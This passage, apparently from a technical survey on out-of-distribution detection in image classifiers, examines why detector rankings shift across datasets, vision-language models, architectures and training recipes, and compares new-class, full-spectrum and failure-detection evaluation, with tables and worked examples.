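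NegLabel depends on a third kind of information, the words it adds. The words it selects for different ID datasets overlap with the ImageNet list by at least 89%. Relative to MCM, adding these words lowers FPR@95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raises it by 38.4 points on MNIST.

De la Jara and colleagues tested their explanation by adding the missing information to existing scores. Their method converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images and uses the lowest. MCM already measures sharpness, so adding level should help it more than adding sharpness. Averaged over five datasets, adding level lowered MCM's FPR@95 from 42.6% to 32.0%, while adding more information about sharpness lowered it only to 37.5%. Adding random noise raised it to 54.1%, so the improvement doesn't come just from combining more numbers. On the three models, the method lowered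 MCM's average error but made MCM worse on 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

### Does this explain ordinary classifiers?

The calculation with (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2) holds for any classifier, because adding a constant to every logit never changes the softmax. But this effect matters much less in OpenOOD's ordinary classifiers than in CLIP. On near-OOD images, the MSP and the maximum logit are within one AUROC point of each other on all four benchmarks, though their order changes, with the MSP ahead on CIFAR-10 and the maximum logit ahead on CIFAR-100. The largest gap is on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, where the maximum logit leads by 4.3 points.

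The energy score also behaves differently in CLIP because the similarities that CLIP uses as logits lie close together, so the score mostly follows their average. An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has an energy score of 1.302, while an image with three similarities of 0.25 has a higher score, 1.349, despite its weaker best match. In an ordinary classifier, the logits are usually far enough apart for the largest to dominate the sum, so the energy score ranks images much as the maximum logit does. The energy score and maximum logit have near-OOD AUROCs of 75.9% and 76.5% on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, and average 48.8% and 48.7% in the medical tests.

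Level and sharpness also can't explain the largest reversals in ordinary classifiers, which are between scores that use the logits and scores that use the features, such as nearest neighbours. The features contain information that the last layer discards. De la Jara and colleagues treat Mahalanobis as the counterpart of level in the features, but the two can differ greatly. On simple line drawings, Mahalanobis accepts none of the outliers and the maximum logit accepts 40%. Different datasets probably favour different information in other models too, not only in vision-language models, but the two properties they identify explain only part of this.

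### Would an average rank settle it?

One way to pick an overall winner is to rank the detectors on each dataset and average the ranks. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, points out that averaging ranks gives the gap between first and fifth place the same weight as the gap between 21st and 25th. Because ranks also ignore the size of each lead, a detector can come first by winning narrowly on many datasets, even if it fails badly on a few.

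A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with two classifiers, A and B, tested on 20 datasets. A has an accuracy of 50% on the first ten and 80% on the other ten, and B has the reverse, so their average accuracy is the same. Three more classifiers are then added. On the first ten datasets, all three fall between A and B, so B ranks four places ahead of A. On the other ten, none falls between them, so A ranks only one place ahead of B. B's average rank is now 1.5 places better than A's, and the difference is significant under the usual test, although neither classifier's results have changed.

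They warn that this can happen when researchers include weaker variants of their own method, because the variants can push a competitor further down the ranking. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared. These tests remove the influence of other methods, but their results still depend on the choice of datasets.

Painsky instead estimates how likely each method is to come first on a future dataset, using its lower placings as well as its wins. Like most such approaches, this assumes the rankings on different datasets are independent draws from the same distribution. The datasets in OOD tests don't fit that assumption well. Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairings use only three ID datasets, and five of De la Jara and colleagues' 17 ID datasets are different styles of DomainNet.

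De la Jara and colleagues' results show how much rankings depend on the choice of datasets. Their summary omits one of the 17 ID datasets because its images overlap with the outliers. The table compares the winners on the remaining 16 with the winners on the five that keep OpenOOD's outliers. The average ranks and the five-dataset figures are calculated from the published percentages.

| ID datasets | Lowest mean FPR@95 | Best average rank | Lowest worst-case FPR@95 |
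|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Mahalanobis (34.9%) | Mahalanobis (2.4) | NegLabel (89%) |
| The five with OpenOOD's outliers | GL-MCM (39.2%) | GL-MCM (2.6) | GL-MCM (68%) |

Relying on an average across datasets means assuming that the user's future datasets will resemble the tested ones in the same proportions, so the average may be irrelevant to someone who will use a detector on only one kind of image.

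### Would a worst-case rule be safer?

A worst-case rule chooses the detector whose worst result is the least bad. It requires a list of the conditions that might occur but not their frequencies, and the choice can depend on a single condition in that list. Over the 16 datasets, the detectors' worst-case FPR@95 ranges from 89% to 100%. The rule selects NegLabel, which is still not a safe choice because it accepts 89% of outliers on its worst dataset.

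*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any fixed ID distribution, some distribution of outliers makes the detector no better than guessing. For example, if a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and all the outliers are drawn from the inputs it accepts, it flags none of the outliers. Any claim of reliable detection therefore needs some assumption about the outliers. The theorem doesn't predict failure in a particular application, because it allows any outliers, even ones identical to ID images.

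*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) finds that detection is learnable only when the possible distributions and the available detectors meet certain conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that uniform detection is impossible when the set of possible distributions is broad enough.

Another version of the rule uses each detector's gap to the best detector on the same dataset, so a dataset that is hard for every detector doesn't decide the result. By this measure, Mahalanobis is the safest of the seven detectors on the 16 datasets. It is never more than 57 points behind the best, while NegLabel is 70 points behind on MNIST. But like an average rank, this measure depends on which detectors are compared, and a gap of 57 points is still very large.

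### Choosing a detector for each dataset

No fixed choice of detector works everywhere, so some researchers choose detectors separately for each use. Wisell and Sekeh measure each detector's AUROC on a small labelled sample from where the system will be used. They then combine the detectors, giving no weight to any with an AUROC of 50% or lower and more weight to those with higher AUROCs. On one set of bowel-tissue images, weighting all nine detectors this way gave an AUROC of 78.7%, compared with 68.6% for equal weights.

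Wisell and Sekeh's full system, SABRE, uses language models to decide which detectors to run on each image. It reached 76.3%, while choosing detectors at random with the same weights reached 76.6%, so the benefit came from the labelled sample rather than the language models' choices. The best single detector reached 79.9%, but a user wouldn't know in advance which one that was. In one experiment, 50 labelled images were enough. However, the sample has to contain outliers, and in these tests they came from the same collections as the test outliers, so the results don't show how well the weights would work on a new kind of outlier.

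*MetaOOD* (2024) instead uses detectors' results on earlier dataset pairings to predict which one will work best on a new pairing. Across 24 test pairings, its choices ranked better on average than those of 11 alternatives, including always using ODIN and always using the MSP. The method needs no labelled outliers from the new pairing, but it relies on that pairing resembling some of the earlier ones.

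## Why do rankings change between classifiers?

Changing the classifier can change how the scores rank, even when the known classes and the outliers stay the same. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested post-hoc scores on a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. On the ResNet-50, ASH and ReAct were the two best scores for both near-OOD images (AUROCs of 78.2% and 77.4%) and far-OOD images (95.7% and 93.7%), but both did much worse on the two transformers. The relative Mahalanobis score beat the MSP by only about one point on the ResNet-50, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but it improved on the transformers.

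Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the fall on more networks. These are average AUROCs over the benchmark's five outlier datasets:

| Score | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 76.8% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 56.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
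| SCALE | 90.4% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

ASH-S is the version of ASH that scales up the activations it keeps, while SCALE scales up every activation. RAS, Guglielmo and Masana's own method, sorts an image's activations and replaces each one with the average value at that rank among ID images.

On the ViT, ASH-S does far worse than guessing, while ReAct's AUROC is only eight points lower than on the ResNet-50. The energy score that ReAct builds on falls by almost 12 points between the same two models, so capping the activations still helps. RAS ranks first on ConvNeXt-B and the ViT but below ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE on the ResNet-50.

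The NINCO study, *In or Out?*, found similar instability in distance scores. It compared eleven detection methods across many architectures and training schemes, and many did not consistently improve on the MSP. The Mahalanobis score with a pretrained ViT was the best single detector, but the same score often did worse with other models. The relative Mahalanobis score improved on the MSP more consistently.

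A more accurate classifier can make the Mahalanobis score worse. In *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), the score's FPR@95 on NINCO was 31.3% with a ViT that has 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but 58.2% with a SwinV2-B that has 87.1% accuracy. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the SwinV2-B, even the MSP did better, at 48.2%.

### Architecture, pretraining and recipe

Published networks differ in architecture, pretraining data and training recipe, which includes the loss function and image augmentation. A ResNet and a ViT usually differ in all three. Müller and Hein tested 16 scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers, some of which share an architecture. The next table gives FPR@95 for four versions of ViT-B/16, averaged over OpenOOD's five outlier datasets. "Augreg" is a carefully chosen combination of image augmentation and regularisation, and "augreg2" is a variant of it.

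| Training of the ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | ViM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K (augreg) | 84.5% | 46.5% | 33.7% | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K (augreg2) | 85.1% | 55.3% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet-1K only (augreg) | 79.2% | 64.3% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 49.6% |
| CLIP, then a 12,000-class ImageNet set | 86.2% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 35.5% | 43.2% |

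The first and third rows show the effect of pretraining. Without ImageNet-21K, every score performs worse, but ViM declines the most. It drops from second to eleventh of the 16 scores, and its lead over the MSP shrinks from 19.6 points to 0.9. The first two rows have the same architecture and pretraining data but different training recipes. Between them, the Mahalanobis score drops from first place to thirteenth, while the classifier's accuracy rises slightly.

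Two ResNet-50s differ even more. One has 80.9% accuracy. The other has 78.7% accuracy and learned its features by supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart.

| ResNet-50 | MSP | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.9% accuracy | 72.0% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 80.3% | 49.5% |
| Supervised contrastive | 54.0% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% | 95.5% |

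The Mahalanobis score is the best of the 16 on the first network and the worst on the second, where ASH-S is the best. A Spearman rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Calculated from the published figures for all 16 scores, it is −0.36 between these two networks and 0.97 between the first ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers. In this case, training changed the ranking far more than depth did.

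On OpenOOD's own ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.2%, the Mahalanobis score ranks 17th of 19 for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Because rankings differ between ResNet-50s with different weights, a paper that reports results "on a ResNet-50" has to specify the weights as well. Small design changes can also affect results. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found that detection results were unstable across three variations of the same convolutional architectures.

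### Recipes that raise accuracy

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest controlled study of training recipes. It tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The eight outlier sets ranged from SSB-hard and NINCO to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to give better OOD detection only among the weaker networks, although researchers have often assumed that this holds generally. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), −0.08 for those above it, and 0.04 over all the networks. Most of the weaker networks were trained on adversarial images, which lowers accuracy and brings the logits closer together, so the positive correlation may not apply to ordinary training.

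The scores responded differently to the newer recipes. SCALE and ReAct lost a lot of their performance as accuracy rose above the standard level, whereas GEN lost almost none. KLM, which compares an image's class probabilities with a typical pattern for each class, didn't decline. Outdated settings probably don't explain these differences, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned the adjustable scores on validation images instead of relying on the defaults, which they note usually suit the standard recipe.

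Newer recipes have the same effect on other architectures. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) compared two generations of networks from torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models. The second generation was more accurate but worse at OOD detection, in both convolutional networks and transformers. Xiong and colleagues trace the drop to the largest logits of ID and OOD images and blame certain augmentations (alterations of the training images).

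Krumpl and colleagues point to two such augmentations, MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training images and their labels. They found that strong regularisation of this kind narrows the range of the largest logits, so known images and outliers overlap more. A simple calculation suggests why. If a blended image is labelled 60% dog and 40% car, the training loss is lowest when the two logits differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For an unblended image of a dog, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Training on blends therefore discourages the high logits that would otherwise distinguish known images from outliers.

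Augmentation can also help. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of one image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC rose by 4.0 points and the MSP's by 1.5. RegMixup adds blends of different images to the normal training images. On ImageNet-200, it raised the MSP from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%, so the MSP's lead grew from 0.9 points to 4.7.

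### Scaling when activations can be negative

ASH-S and SCALE depend on penultimate features never being negative, a property of older networks. A ResNet passes its activations through a ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Many newer networks use functions such as GELU or SiLU, which let some negative values through. In Guglielmo and Masana's list of ten highly accurate ImageNet models, only two have penultimate features that are never negative.

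SCALE adds up all of an image's activations to get Q, then adds up only those above a chosen percentile to get Qₚ. It multiplies every activation by eʳ, where

r = Q / Qₚ.

ASH-S uses the same factor but first sets the activations below the percentile to zero. With a ReLU, Qₚ can't be larger than Q, so r is at least 1 and the factor always amplifies the remaining activations. Larger activations generally give larger logits and a higher energy score, so the method works if known images get larger factors than outliers.

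This example uses a known image and an outlier with four activations each, and Qₚ covers the two largest. In the last two rows, every activation is lower by 3.

| Image | Activations | Q | Qₚ | r | Factor eʳ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 7 | 1.43 | 4.17 |
| Outlier | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 3.04 |
| Known, shifted | 1, 0, −1, −2 | −2 | 1 | −2.00 | 0.14 |
| Outlier, shifted | 3, 0, −2, −3 | −2 | 3 | −0.67 | 0.51 |

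Before the shift, SCALE amplifies the known image more than the outlier, as intended. After the shift, it shrinks both, but shrinks the known image more. The shift needn't change the classifier's predictions, because the last layer can cancel it by adding a constant to each logit. SCALE could therefore rank outliers in opposite ways for two networks that make identical predictions on every image.

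The shift also changes the effect of pruning. In the unshifted outlier, ASH-S removes the values 1 and 0, which contribute little, but in the shifted one it removes −2 and −3. If the last layer gives the fourth feature a weight of −1 for some class, the activation of −3 adds 3 to that class's logit, and pruning discards this contribution.

This mechanism fits the failures better than a division between transformers and convolutional networks does. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional, but their activations can be negative, and ASH-S fails on both. ASH-S did worse than guessing on 25 of Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, accepting more than 95% of outliers.

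A ReLU doesn't guarantee good detection, though. ASH-S accepted 80.3% of outliers on the ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy. Guglielmo and Masana also checked the theory behind SCALE, which assumes that activations have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation on known images than on outliers. The assumption was false in three of OpenOOD's four main setups, all of which use a ReLU. In those three, pruning separated known images from outliers better than scaling did at many percentiles.

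### Distances and the length of features

The Mahalanobis score has no trouble with negative values, but its shared covariance matrix C fits the features only if every class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same spread. If this were true, the squared length of a feature vector h from a class with mean μ would average

E‖h‖² = tr(C) + ‖μ‖²,

where tr(C) is the sum of the variances of the individual features. With hundreds of features, most vectors in the class would have nearly this length. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in SwinV2-B vary far more than this, both within classes and between them.

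They also measured how much the classes differ in spread. For a class with its own covariance matrix Cᵢ, let

A = C^(−1/2) (Cᵢ − C) C^(−1/2).

For any unit vector u, uᵀAu is roughly the relative error from using the shared matrix instead of the class's own. Müller and Hein averaged its square over all directions and classes and got 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, but only 0.05 for the augreg ViT on which the Mahalanobis score does so well.

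These differences matter because images with longer features tend to get larger distances, whether or not they are outliers. For example, suppose two classes have mean features (10, 0) and (0, 2), and C is the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance. A known image of the first class has features (14, 0), which point in the same direction as its class mean but are unusually long. Its squared distance to the nearest mean is 16. An outlier at (0.71, 0.71) points halfway between the two classes, but its squared distance is only about 2.2, so it is scored as more familiar than the known image.

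Mahalanobis++ removes this effect by scaling features to length one. If we keep C as the identity matrix for simplicity, the class means become (1, 0) and (0, 1), the known image has a distance of zero, and the outlier has a squared distance of about 0.59. On real images, scaling lowered the FPR@95 of SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT without scaling. It also reduced the measured difference in spread between classes from 0.26 to 0.12.

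Scaling helped on 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions were augreg ViTs, whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. It helped most on the contrastively trained ResNet-50, where FPR@95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Contrastive training usually compares only the directions of features, so it does little to keep their lengths consistent.

How well a score works depends on how a network arranges its features, and feature length is one part of that arrangement. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz studied several variants of the Mahalanobis score on a wide range of large pretrained networks. They found that no variant is reliable in every setting, and that results can shift substantially with the pretraining data and fine-tuning method.

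### Is there a stable winner?

A more recent test suggests that Mahalanobis scores may at least be a good default. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 scores on eight classifiers for *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. On every classifier, some version of the Mahalanobis score was the best or within 2.3 points of it. The table gives FPR@95. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are large networks that learned their features without labels, and only their last layer was trained on the ImageNet classes.

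| Classifier | Best score | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 88.9% | 91.0% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 73.3% (NAC) | 73.4% | 84.6% | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.2% | 70.8% | 79.7% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.0% | 74.5% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 68.7% (ViM) | 71.1% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 69.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 67.8% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
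| EVA02-L | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4% | 70.8% | 93.0% | 74.8% | 64.4% |

Four of the 21 scores belong to the family, which gives it four chances to do well on each classifier. But one member, relative Mahalanobis++, does well on all of them by itself and is never more than 2.3 points behind the best score. Plain Mahalanobis is much less dependable and trails by 28.6 points on DINOv3. The energy score's position also changes, from nearly tied for first on SwinV2-B to 8.7 points behind on the ResNet-50. With only 655 outliers, the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

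The family ranks first less often on other outliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested EVA02-L on 13 older outlier datasets, and one of its four versions had the lowest FPR@95 on only six. ViM and NECO, another score based on the penultimate features, each ranked first on two, and three other scores ranked first on one each.

The family also did well in Müller and Hein's results, which cover more classifiers. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average FPR@95 (34.9%, against 41.9% for ViM and 52.7% for the MSP). It was the best score on about two-thirds of the 44 networks and was never more than 3.9 points behind the best. It also ranked first on seven of eight classifiers trained for CIFAR-100. Müller and Hein were testing their own method, so Rozumnyi and colleagues' results are a useful independent check on new images.

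The two studies differ on which version is steadier across classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis++ is steadier on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, but in Müller and Hein's tests it is more than 20 points behind the best score on all four ResNets. Mahalanobis++ is steadier in their tests but is 10.4 points behind on DINOv3. Scaling the features makes distance scores much less sensitive to the classifier, but someone using a new network would still have to compare the two versions on it.

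## Should a detector flag new classes, changed images or likely errors?

Suppose a classifier trained on sharp photographs of cats and dogs receives a blurred photograph of a dog. Whether a detector should flag it depends on what the detector is for. The rankings in the previous sections mostly come from new-class detection, in which a detector should flag images of classes the classifier was not trained on and accept the rest. Full-spectrum evaluation has the same goal but adds changed images of known classes, such as the blurred dog, and counts them as ID, so the detector should accept them. In failure detection, a detector should flag every image the classifier gets wrong, whether its class is known or new.

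| Image | Prediction | New classes only | Full-spectrum | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | Dog | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Sharp dog | Cat | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred dog | Dog | Not in the test | Accept | Accept |
| Blurred dog | Cat | Not in the test | Accept | Flag |
| Airplane | Cat or dog | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Some researchers want a detector to flag every changed image, even if its class is known. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, which will probably perform worse even if every image belongs to a known class.

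Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, point out that it makes sense to accept all changed images if the classifier gets them all right, and to flag them all if it gets them all wrong. Real classifiers fall in between. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 classifies 36.2% of images correctly, and a CLIP model with a similar network classifies 60.6% correctly. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, the MSP accepts 71.6% of these renditions on the ResNet-50 and 92.3% on CLIP. CLIP therefore looks worse if a detector should flag every rendition, although it classifies far more of them correctly.

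### Counting changed images as ID

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced full-spectrum evaluation because existing benchmarks either left out changed images of known classes or treated them as OOD. It argues that both choices conflict with the goal of generalising beyond the training data.

For the full-spectrum version of the ImageNet-1K test in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues add three sets of changed images to the ID side and leave the outliers as they were. The sets are ImageNet-R, 10,000 images from ImageNet-C with corruptions such as blur and noise, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs gathered in much the same way as the original ones. These are the AUROCs on a ResNet-50:

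| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

GradNorm uses the gradients of the network's last layer, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. On near-OOD images, the MSP goes from three points ahead of GradNorm to two points behind it when the extra ID images are added. Both tests use the same network and outliers, so the added images must have caused the reversal.

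The published figures also show how the scores do on the changed images alone. The full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average of the values for unchanged and changed images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and the other two sets supply 10,000 each, which makes 50,000 changed images out of 95,000 ID images. For the MSP, the AUROC between changed images and near-OOD images is therefore

(95 × 60.79% − 45 × 76.02%) / 50 ≈ 47%.

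The figure for GradNorm is about 53%. It scores highest on the full-spectrum test, although it barely separates changed images of known classes from images of new classes.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting changed images. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call an altered picture of a dog unknown, and flagging it would withhold a prediction that might be correct. But the ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.18% on ordinary images to 54.35% on the full-spectrum mixture, which implies only about 35% on the changed images. Full-spectrum evaluation therefore rewards a detector for accepting many wrong predictions. This is reasonable if the user only wants to find new classes, but not if they will act on the predictions.

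Training can make scores less sensitive to changes in appearance. Training with AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on near-OOD images from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best result Zhang and colleagues report for this test. This is still below the 76.02% that plain MSP reaches in the standard test.

### New classes with little change in appearance

Another way to separate the two kinds of shift is to find outliers that look like the training images. The *ImageNet-OOD* dataset by Yang and colleagues contains 31,807 images from 637 ImageNet-21K classes, whose photographs were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K.

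To choose the classes, Yang and colleagues had to decide what counts as new. In their example, a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle" may in effect have learned to distinguish animals from vehicles, so a cat could be either a new class or an unusual animal. To avoid such cases, they replaced each known class with the broadest category that still kept it separate from the other known classes, and excluded everything in those categories. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes from the remainder by hand and six hours removing mislabelled images.

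They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for six of the scores.

| Score | New classes: OpenImage-O | New classes: *ImageNet-OOD* | New classes against ImageNet-R | Failures: ImageNet-1K and *ImageNet-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
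| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 84.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |

ASH-B, a version of ASH that gives all the activations it keeps the same value, beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores beats the MSP by more than 0.9 points. Much of the newer scores' advantage on OpenImage-O may therefore come from differences in how the photographs look. However, the two datasets also contain different classes, so appearance may not explain all of the drop in that advantage.

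The choice of networks and settings also limits the result. Yang and colleagues took each score's settings from its original paper and used them on all 13 networks. ReAct reached only 63.4% on *ImageNet-OOD*, perhaps partly because its cap didn't suit some of the networks. They also didn't test transformers, on which several feature-based scores do much better.

The ImageNet-R column gives more direct evidence of sensitivity to appearance. Here the renditions count as ID and *ImageNet-OOD* as OOD, and all nine scores fall below 50%. They tend to rank an ordinary photograph of a new class as more familiar than a drawing of a known one. The MSP performs best of the nine. GradNorm overtook it in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, but Yang and colleagues didn't test GradNorm.

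The energy score, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the new classes, even at similar distances from ImageNet. To compare them, Yang and colleagues divided both datasets into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet image, using features from a network not trained on ImageNet.

They also zoomed in on one photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it, and its confidence fell only from almost 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, every score ranked the ostrich above 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, the MSP still ranked it above 95.3%, but ViM ranked it above only 61.6%. A score can therefore change greatly while the prediction stays the same, though one photograph can't show how common such drops are.

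### Scores from untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also computed seven of the scores on five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks had learned no classes, so no images were in-distribution for them, and the scores should have separated ImageNet from other images no better than chance.

On *ImageNet-OOD* the AUROC was indeed close to 50%. But the scores tended to rate heavily blurred images as OOD, and noisy images and renditions as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. Some simple image properties evidently affect the scores regardless of what the network has learned. Training changes the features, so the experiment doesn't show how much these properties contribute in a trained network. But it gives another reason to doubt that success on a dataset with a distinctive look comes from recognising new classes.

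### How a score can gain by accepting errors

In the table above, the maximum logit scores 0.7 points higher than the MSP at finding new classes but 2.8 points lower at finding failures. A detector should flag every *ImageNet-OOD* image in both tests. The tests differ only in the correct response to misclassified ImageNet images, which a detector should accept in the new-class test and flag in the failure test.

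If a is the classifier's accuracy on ID images, its AUROC for new classes has two parts:

AUROC = a · P(correct > new) + (1 − a) · P(wrong > new).

P(wrong > new), for example, is the probability that a misclassified ID image scores higher than an image of a new class. A score's AUROC can therefore improve when misclassified images get higher values, even if the values for new-class images stay the same.

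For example, suppose that a correctly classified image scores 0.7, an image of a new class 0.5 and a misclassified image 0.4. The AUROC for new classes is 50%, because only one of the two ID images scores higher than the new-class image. The AUROC for failures is 100%, because the correctly classified image scores higher than both of the others. If the misclassified image instead scores 0.8, the AUROC is 100% for new classes and 50% for failures.

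Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared how the MSP and the maximum logit ranked the images. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically. The MSP ranked correctly classified images slightly higher, while the maximum logit ranked misclassified images higher. The maximum logit's small lead in the new-class test therefore came from accepting more of the classifier's mistakes.

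Changing the threshold has a similar effect. Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ID images instead of 95% of all ID images. Misclassified images usually score lower, so leaving them out raises the threshold. On a ResNet-50, all five scores tested then accepted fewer images of new classes. The MSP improved the most and performed about as well as the more advanced scores.

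### The case for detecting errors

Researchers often present OOD detection as a way to prevent wrong predictions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a test for this purpose should measure whether a score finds wrong predictions. The standard test instead rewards a score for accepting misclassified ID images.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) add in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that it is often unclear which images count as OOD. As they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step marks an obvious boundary between ID and OOD. But it is easy to check whether the network classified a labelled image correctly.

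They also calculated the results for a perfect OOD detector, one that flags exactly the images labelled OOD. In 18 tests with new classes, it raised no false alarms, because the classifier gets every image from a new class wrong. But in more than half of the tests it missed over 7% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted every misclassified ID image.

These tests contained many outliers, which makes the perfect detector look better than it would in most applications. When new classes are rarer, detecting them catches a smaller share of the classifier's errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and the classifier gets 6% of the other 9,900 wrong. It then makes 694 errors, and a perfect new-class detector catches only the 100 on new classes, or 14% of the total.

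In Averly and Chao's experiments, the MSP was the best of five scores at finding misclassified ImageNet images on every network they tried, and generally the best at separating right from wrong predictions on changed images. No score was clearly best at detecting new classes. This difference makes sense because training a classifier to assign high probability to the right class directly shapes the probability that the MSP uses.

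Later work on monitoring safety-critical systems adopts the same target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever their source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) widens the definition so that a monitor should reject inputs on which the model isn't acceptably accurate. This also covers systems that predict a quantity, whose answers are almost never exactly right.

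### Risk-coverage curves

Failure detection can be measured by computing an AUROC between right and wrong predictions. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the risk-coverage curve, which also accounts for the classifier's accuracy. Coverage is the share of images the detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images the classifier gets wrong. The curve starts with only the highest-scoring image and adds the others in descending order of score.

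Here is the calculation for five invented images:

| Image added | Score | Prediction | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0/1 |
| Blurred dog | 0.80 | Right | 40% | 0/2 |
| Airplane | 0.70 | Wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| Sharp cat | 0.60 | Right | 80% | 1/4 |
| Another blurred dog | 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk, here 0.197, and lower is better. With n images ranked by score and eₖ errors among the top k,

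AURC = (1/n) Σₖ eₖ/k.

A perfect ranking would put the cat above the airplane and give 0.13. The value can't reach zero because the classifier still gets two images wrong.

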